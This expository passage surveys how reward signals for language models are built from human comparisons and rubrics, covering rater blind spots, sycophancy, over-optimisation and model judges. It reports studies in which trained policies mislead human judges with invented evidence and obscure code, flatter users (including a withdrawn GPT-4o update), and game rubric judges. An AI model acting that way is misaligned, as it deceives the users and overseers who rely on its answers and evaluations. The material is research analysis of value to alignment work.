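Collecting more comparisons would not necessarily correct this, because raters can choose only from the replies they see. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. Asking for four replies that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%, so the models could already write the missing replies but rarely did so unprompted. Prompting one model this way produced better training data for learning different groups' preferences than ordinary replies from 21 models.

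Even when suitable replies are available, training on a single reward can make a model give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, though the majority is modest. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular condolence and 40% the religious one, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy gives the secular reply 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the secular reply 98% of the time. Developers usually choose β for other reasons, so they can reduce the minority's influence this much without having decided to.

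It is less clear that a rater's nationality or background predicts their choices. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites a study in which people from five English-speaking countries disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared original replies to provocative prompts with toned-down versions. Native speakers of South Asian languages had 50% lower odds of preferring the toned-down version than native English speakers, but the study found no statistically significant evidence that language, location or experience affected the overall preference. Cheng and colleagues likewise found no significant differences by race, gender or age in how people responded to human-like tone.

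Comparisons avoid one cultural difference that affects scores. *Culture is Everywhere* cites a study in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high marks. But if two raters choose differently because their ideas of good manners differ, a comparison records the disagreement without resolving it.

Small groups of raters make the problem worse. For *CARE* (2025), two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers scored how well replies matched their own culture's expectations, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs. Two people can catch a reply that would embarrass almost anyone in their country, such as a wrong form of address at a funeral, but they can't represent the range of views that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found within each country. Where that range matters, a policy that asks the user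 what they want may do better than one trained on an average.

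## When the preferred response is not the better one

Comparisons are worth collecting only if people's choices track the quality developers want, and still do after a policy has trained hard against them. This third condition can fail in several ways. A rater may mistakenly believe a chatbot that confidently tells the tenant to apply to a tribunal that doesn't exist. Raters may correctly choose a long reply because it names the right tribunal, but the reward model may learn to favour length instead. Or the tenant may enjoy hearing that the landlord is a crook and prefer that to hearing that the lease allows the deduction, a real preference but a poor guide to what would help the tenant.

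More comparisons of the same kind may correct the reward model's mistake about length. They would only reinforce the invented tribunal and the flattery.

### What raters can't see

In the 2017 experiments that produced the backflip, a robot being trained to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Raters couldn't judge depth from the flat image. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. More comparisons without the lines would not have helped, because raters would have made the same mistake each time.

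A hand-written reward would have been better at detecting the grasp. A simulator records where every object is, so a program could require the object to rise when the hand does.

People can miss errors in text too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. One policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another solved programming problems. For 250 questions per task, people judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. For the programming problems, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

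The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output as correct, counting only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
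| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The judges put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

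The last row involves no learned reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, which resembled the tests that people wrote. This weak hand-written reward had much the same effect as the reward models. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the policies improved and misled people far less often. A thorough checker is the better reward where one exists.

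The story results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so sounding convincing was the main way left to earn reward.

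Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

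In a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that many developers shorten inputs, and that people with little time can't check long documents either. Many raters do have little time, but that doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. The experiment shows what training can do when persuasion earns reward and accuracy doesn't, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy could answer accurately.

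The judges in the study were already skilled, so hiring experts is not enough if they have only three minutes for a long story. Developers can give raters more time, or give them tools that generate test cases, criticise an answer or split the task into parts. Wen and colleagues note that few researchers have tried such tools on subtle, misleading errors, so it is unclear how much they help.

### Flattery

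A rater may also favour a reply because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces the early evidence. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that chatbots echo the views users express. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants already on the market, and found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. Many later papers concluded from this that preference training causes sycophancy.

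The best-known case in which users seemed to prefer a worse response is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had responded well.

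Those votes were reactions to single replies, so the case is weak evidence about paired comparisons by trained raters. It does show the danger of using the same kind of evidence for training and for the final check. The votes and the trials both measured what users liked at the time, so the trials were unlikely to reveal a fault in the votes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

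Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation on three open models with three to eight billion parameters, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They measured how often each version dropped a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or gave socially flattering advice, such as advice that accepted a questionable premise. The table shows these percentages averaged over the three models.

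| Stage | Dropped a correct answer | Agreed with an opinion | Flattering advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation or preference training | 67.8 | 71.7 | 47.2 |
| After imitation | 54.9 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| After preference training | 52.3 | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Final version | 52.1 | 92.9 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on agreement with opinions, came when one model trained on verifiable rewards, so a reward computed by a program doesn't prevent sycophancy.

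Preferences may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. Much of the text these models imitated came from larger commercial models, which had themselves been trained on preferences. In the preference data, chosen replies also showed more of the models' internal pattern for sycophancy than rejected ones did. Preferences therefore seem to encourage flattery, but the effect in these models was usually weak.

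Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured that push in three collections of human choices. They had a model judge assess both the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The last column covers only false or indefensible claims about morals and personal relationships.

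| Collection | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest and partly justified, because people also preferred agreement when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured pushing back. The two datasets differ in raters, prompts and instructions, so it is uncertain why their preferences differ. A developer can choose between such datasets, or give less weight to pairs in which raters preferred agreement with a false claim.

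Small gaps matter because training with a weak KL penalty can enlarge them, as with the secular and religious condolences. If Anthropic's ties count as half a win for each side, the more agreeable reply wins about 55% of the time. If that gap were the same on every prompt, training with β = 0.1 would take a model from agreeing with users half the time to agreeing 89% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this happens. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting model's replies. If each reply either agrees or doesn't, and a share p agree, then

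covariance = p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not)

If this is positive, agreement becomes more common at first, even when the highest-scoring reply disagrees. As a correction, the same work proposes that training find the policy closest to the ordinary result among those that agree no more often than the starting model did. That would stop the drift, but it could also stop a policy from learning to agree with users who are right, unless developers apply it only to false claims.

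Users' ratings can also favor less accurate models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model. When simulated users argued for wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and a version told to flatter heavily 8.7%. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each asked one for feedback on emails. These participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

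Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making an assistant firmer, but wouldn't encourage extra flattery. The tasks may also have understated the value of accuracy. A question such as whether to adopt a four-day working week has no correct answer, and the emails were about equally good whichever version of the assistant participants used, so they had little chance to benefit from being corrected.

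Sycophancy is also hard to measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers across ten models, and another in which phrasing a claim as a question substantially changed the result. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement. If preference training inevitably made models more sycophantic, one might expect newer models to be worse, though developers have also been working to reduce sycophancy.

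A written reward can solve part of the problem. Where the answer is known, a program can challenge the policy and deduct points if the policy abandons a correct answer, but no program can judge whether a user's poem deserved the praise it got.

### Cleaning up the choices

Developers can try to remove bad judgements before fitting the reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) first fitted a reward model to all the human choices, then reversed every choice that the model disagreed with, which was 25% of Anthropic's comparisons and 20% of a set of summary comparisons. On Anthropic's prompts, policies trained on the altered data beat an imitation-trained model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for policies trained on the original data. On summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%.

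The method assumes that the majority pattern is right. It can correct a careless click, but it also overrules a minority with good reasons and can't correct a mistake that most raters share. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If all three are swayed by the same confident tone, the second and third raters don't make the result more accurate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that shared working conditions can cause such errors, and that checking how often raters agree won't remove them.

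Removing unreliable raters can change the data even more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) filtered out people who gave inconsistent answers. For 18.6% of prompts, this changed the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful. Filtering for consistency doesn't guarantee correct labels, though, because raters can be consistently wrong.

### When the reward model prefers length

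A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from perfect choices, because the data doesn't include people's reasons for them. Suppose raters compare replies of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones usually win because they contain more useful facts. The model could learn to add half a point for every 100 words. That works well within this range, but it gives a rambling 2,000-word reply a bonus of ten points. The model can also overvalue headings and bullet points if they were common in well-organised replies.

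Wen and colleagues cite a study in which a policy trained on a model of Stack Exchange users' votes wrote longer and worse answers. OpenAI researchers have also seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

An obvious correction is to subtract points for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this in methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons. The correction changed how much quality the policy gained for a given departure from the starting model, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, possibly because a policy that can no longer gain from length will exploit another feature that the reward gets wrong.

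A written limit is still the simplest solution when developers know how long a reply should be. For example, if a caption has to fit in 80 characters, they can check its length without a rater. The right length for a reply to the tenant depends on how complicated the dispute is.

### How far a policy can safely move

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the team used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team fitted other reward models, mostly much smaller, to those labels. They then optimised against the fitted models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

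They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the same quantity that the KL penalty limits. Let Q be the gain in true quality, and let a and b be positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The simplest way to optimise is to write n replies and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found

Q = d(a − bd)

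Quality is highest at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. For picking the best of n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing from 60,000 raises d to 3.2 and loses a third of the peak gain. The team derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

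For reinforcement learning, the relation was

Q = d(a − b log d)

The gain peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. The reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with real raters judging summaries.

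Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, where quality and noise both follow bell curves and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality. A reply that scores 4 points above average will on average be 3 points better than a typical one, so a higher score still means a better reply on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike any in the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

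Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

The KL penalty is popular, but it helped only by keeping the policy from moving as far from its starting point. At any given distance, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

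Fresh comparisons look more promising. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and refit the reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + bd log k

so refitting adds bd log k. In the example above, two stages instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become very short. It does agree with experience, such as the endless Pong rallies that appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start.

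The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the formulas describe only reward models' errors in predicting raters' preferences. If the raters themselves favour flattery, the measured score will peak where the policy flatters them most effectively, and collecting new comparisons from them will help the policy reach that point.

The same problem occurs in methods that train a policy without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

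The standard test of a reward model, how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly, is also less informative than it looks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the training choices. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the accuracy. With half of them corrupted, picking the highest-scoring reply was no better than picking at random, although the scores kept rising. Developers need to judge the outputs a reward model selects as well as its predictions.

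A correct hand-written reward avoids these problems because its score matches the goal. But most hand-written rewards for language are only proxies, and when Stiennon and colleagues optimised both ROUGE and learned rewards, ROUGE failed sooner.

### Using an old reward to train a new policy

A reward model can work well for the policy it was trained alongside and fail for another. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in three of nine Atari games. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines the causes in simulations with a known true reward and computer-generated choices.

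In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to run while a reward model learned from comparisons between clips of its movements. Researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots from scratch. Giving the original robot more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its running but made the new robots run worse. With the extra practice, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the clumsy movements every new robot starts with.

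The other experiment used a small world with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely went outside, so the data did not constrain the reward there, and a neural network could give an outdoor square a very high score by accident. Many of the new policies headed for that square and earned almost no true reward.

In a toy world, McKinney and colleagues solved this problem by averaging five reward models. Suppose an indoor square is worth 1, and five networks score an unfamiliar outdoor square at 5, −1, 0, 1 and −2. A policy trained on the first network alone would go outside, but one trained on the average, 0.6, would stay in. With the average, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging can't remove an error that all five networks share, though, such as a bias toward longer responses.

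Developers who only want the trained policy can avoid the issue by discarding the reward model afterward. The issue matters for developers who hope to save money by training next year's model on this year's reward model. In both of these worlds, a hand-written reward would have been better because the true reward was a simple formula that works for any policy.

### Are preferences the right target?

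*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy trained on raters' preferences could pursue the wrong goal even if the raters saw everything and the reward model captured their preferences perfectly.

Their argument begins with the step from choices to preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula is a case of a more general assumption, that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)). Here U is how much the person values the option and β, in this formula, is how reliably they choose. People's mistakes are then random, and rarer when more is at stake. Psychologists have found instead that people err in systematic ways, for example by giving different answers when the wording of a question changes. Choices alone can't reveal the errors, because

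βU(c) = (−β)(−U(c))

so someone who reliably picks what they value makes exactly the same choices as someone with the opposite values who reliably picks the worst option. Developers can reply that nobody takes the second possibility seriously, and that raters can explain their choices. That answers the extreme case, but not the rater who sincerely prefers a confident falsehood.

The next premise is that a single number can't represent what people value. A rater may be unable to rank a blunt, honest reply against a kind, evasive one. If the rater found them equally good, correcting a spelling mistake in one would make it the winner, but the rater may still be unable to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving replies several scores or a range of scores. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. But a chatbot has to send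 something, so it needs some way to choose. A hand-written reward is also a single number, so this premise counts equally against both methods.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In an essay on Interconnects, Lambert notes that people come to like what they see often, so even well-instructed raters' preferences drift over time. But a judgement made on the spot isn't necessarily a bad one. Jurors have no opinion of a case before the trial, and people trust their verdict if the jurors have heard the evidence and had time to think. If people construct preferences this way, there is reason to improve the conditions in which raters judge, and to distrust their quick choices about texts they don't care about.

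People can also genuinely prefer responses that harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, although it worsened their judgement. After discussing a personal conflict with it, they were more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. One possible remedy is to ask people for their preferences later, when they know how things turned out. This would identify advice that ended badly, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may still be satisfied with it a year later.

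Finally, combining many people's preferences doesn't show what is acceptable. A rater might enjoy a cruel joke about a colleague and still think an office assistant shouldn't tell it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that the people affected have agreed on and that suit the system's role, such as the standards for a good general assistant.

Developers can still use comparisons by asking raters which reply a good housing adviser would give, instead of which one they like. Christiano and colleagues' contractors already worked from a written guide, and Anthropic's workers judged harmfulness separately from helpfulness. Raters can misapply a standard as easily as they can misjudge a reply, and somebody has to set the standard. But writing a program to recognise good housing advice would also require setting a standard, and nobody has managed to write such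 a program.

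## Criteria written in words and applied by a model

Comparisons cost money and take raters' time, so the fourth condition for using them is that no cheaper source of reward works as well. When a program can check the answer, a verifiable reward is usually just as good. For other tasks, the main alternative since 2025 has been the rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each reply.

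A rubric is partly a written reward and partly a learned one. Developers can read and edit its criteria, as they can with a program, but a neural network has to judge whether a reply meets them before they produce a score. That network learned what words like "tactful" mean from text and, usually, from human feedback. How much depends on its judgement varies from criteria like "has at most 60 words", which is in effect a hand-written reward, to ones like "sounds warm", which leaves the whole judgement to the model.

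### From criteria to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual form. The rubric for a prompt x has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ. The judge reads a reply y and gives each criterion a verdict c, which is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted average:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known one, and a program checks this, the formula becomes a verifiable reward. Rubrics can also supplement such a reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical answers even when a checker would accept them.

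Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with a reference answer as a guide. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes that a reply earned credit for avoiding. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but it is harder to see where its scores came from. Using one general list for every prompt, with criteria such as "is concise", worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

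### A letter of condolence

Suppose a user called Tom asks a chatbot for a short letter to Priya, a colleague whose father has died. Her father taught Tom's children to play chess. The policy writes three letters:

- Letter A: "I am sorry that your father has died. He taught my children chess. I can collect your post on Thursday."
- Letter B: "I'm so sorry about your father's death. My two still shake hands before they fight over the last biscuit, because he told them that's how you start a game."
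- Letter C: "I was sorry to hear of your father's death. I know exactly how you feel. Time heals, and he is in a better place."

A rubric with Gunjal and colleagues' weights might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids claiming to know how Priya feels | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions a specific memory of her father | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
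| Has at most 60 words | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a specific kind of help | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The rubric identifies the problems with letter C, which makes assumptions about Priya's feelings and could have been sent to anyone. But it ranks A above B, although most people would rather receive B. Letter A meets every criterion but reads like a form Tom filled in. Training on this reward would push the policy towards letters like A that always include an offer of help.

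Developers could remove the criterion about help, but A and B would then tie at 1.00, so the policy would not learn to prefer B. They could add "doesn't read like a form", but they would probably think of this only after seeing letters like A. That criterion is also so vague that the judge would have to decide much as a rater does.

### Rubrics against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions people had given chatbots and had a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B, write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each. A smaller model wrote two replies to each instruction. The large model scored both replies on every question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts, and programs helped with questions such as whether a reply contained a certain word.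 They then trained the smaller model by direct preference optimisation, using the pairs whose scores differed most.

For comparison, they chose the better reply in each pair using two reward models fitted to preferences, Skywork and ArmoRM, and using the same large judge without a checklist. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows explicit instructions. In the last two, a model judge chooses between the policy's reply and another system's.

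| Source of training preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Large judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Large judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

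Only the checklist improved every score. The size of the judge can't explain this, because the same judge without a checklist made the policy slightly worse on all five tests. However, the checklist's clearest wins were on tests that consist of lists of requirements. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with Skywork was 4.4 points ahead.

In most parts of RewardBench, a standard test, the reward models were also better at predicting which reply people had preferred. On its safety questions, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklist method 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

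In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the source of reward in a reinforcement learning run at Alibaba. The average score over five tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when a judge scored single replies under a rubric, and 71.3 when the judge compared replies under a rubric. More than 70% of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from one test, which measures how well the policy grades other models' writing. Training with the conventional reward model gave a slightly higher score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding (82.2 against 81.2).

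The same team compared a rubric judge with a reward model built on the same eight-billion-parameter network. The reward model had learned from 26 million preference pairs, while the judge had no special training. The judge averaged 82.6% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the reward model. The judge did much better on pairs that test reasoning or set good content against attractive style, but the reward model was better at predicting human choices between Chinese replies, with 76.4% accuracy compared with 73.5%.

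Gunjal and colleagues did not test a reward model fitted to preferences, though their results are often cited in favour of rubrics. In one of their experiments on medical conversations, policies scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that graded replies without help, 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on that answer. The test also graded replies against written criteria, in this case by physicians, and that format suited a policy trained on rubrics.

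The evidence favours rubrics when users have stated what they want, or when a reply may be well written but wrong. When the test is only which reply people like, reward models fitted to preferences have performed well compared with rubrics that were not fitted to them.

### What criteria reveal

When a policy learns something unwanted, developers can check which criteria it was satisfying. Viswanathan and colleagues found that early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material. To fix this with a reward model, they would have had to collect comparisons that penalised overviews and refit the model.

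Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out a more basic advantage, which is that you can get a preference from scores on criteria by comparing the totals, but you can't recover the scores from the preference. With five yes-or-no criteria, a letter can receive any of 2⁵ = 32 sets of verdicts, and a choice between two letters doesn't show which set either one received.

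Rubrics save raters' time but use a lot of computing. Viswanathan and colleagues took about four days on eight high-end processors to grade the 130,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning, the judge also has to check every new reply against every criterion throughout training. Xie and colleagues reduced the computing needed by using a small judge and reading its verdicts from its internal activity instead of having it write them out. A judge with eight billion parameters that wrote its verdicts took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it scored lower (0.594 against 0.643). For many developers, computing will still be easier to get than thousands of hours from careful raters.

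### Qualities that resist listing

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics detailed enough for any task. Several models proposed criteria, and another step added harder ones based on what distinguished excellent replies from good ones. Prompts for writing tasks had more than 30 criteria on average. The team used the rubrics to select good replies for a model to imitate, then used them as the reward for reinforcement learning.

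| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena-Hard V2) | 5.2 | 34.9 | 74.4 |
| Creative writing (Creative Writing V3) | 36.0 | 66.9 | 70.4 |

More than half the gain in chat came from reinforcement learning on the rubric, while nearly all the gain in creative writing came from imitating selected examples. The two tests use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that some qualities of a good story are easier to copy from examples than to list in a rubric.

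People and models also disagree most about the criteria that are hardest to define. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, after weighting. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. For the letter to Priya, a model judge and a reader will agree on the word count but may disagree about whether "he taught my children chess" is specific enough.

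### Same rubric, different judges

The choice of judge can matter almost as much as whether the model is trained at all. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same four-billion-parameter model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a medical test, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

Several judges also encouraged long answers. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the policy trained with one judge hit the limit 97% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained model. It also scored lower than that model. Adding a written length penalty to another judge's reward halved the answers' length and slightly raised the score.

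Averaging two judges' scores did not beat the better of the two. Giving more weight to the more confident judge and ignoring replies on which the two strongly disagreed worked better, raising the score to 0.364. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a verdict is unreliable but, as with human raters, it can't be used to detect a bias they share.

### How policies exploit a rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

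score = true quality + bias + noise

where bias includes the judge's liking for long, flattering or self-praising replies. A policy can raise its score by appealing to the bias without improving.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. At regular intervals during training, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these verdicts that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

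Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the reply didn't state, or accepted material that was only roughly on topic. A judge might, for example, count "I will always treasure my memories of him" as mentioning a specific memory. Developers can detect such mistakes by having a stronger model regrade a sample of replies, though the stronger model can be wrong too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses this check.

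Training with a better judge solved only part of the problem. The three stronger models compared the trained policy's medical answers with the original model's. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

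Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that rubrics usually reward including material more than avoiding faults. In theirs, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is fairly easy to list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or tedious. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding material, some of which will be wrong.

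These results are limited because every judge was a model and the team did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. However, model judges usually favour long answers, which makes their preference for the original model's shorter ones more convincing. A person comparing two answers can penalise a fault that nobody thought to list, but a reward model fitted to such comparisons can still miss faults that were rare in its training data.

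### Learning the criteria from comparisons

Many recent systems use comparisons to decide what goes into the rubric. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pair of replies and a record of which one was preferred. A large model explains the difference, quoting evidence from each reply, and condenses the explanation into a few criteria. The team keeps the criteria only if a judge using them picks the preferred reply. A smaller model then learns from 3,000 examples to write such rubrics.

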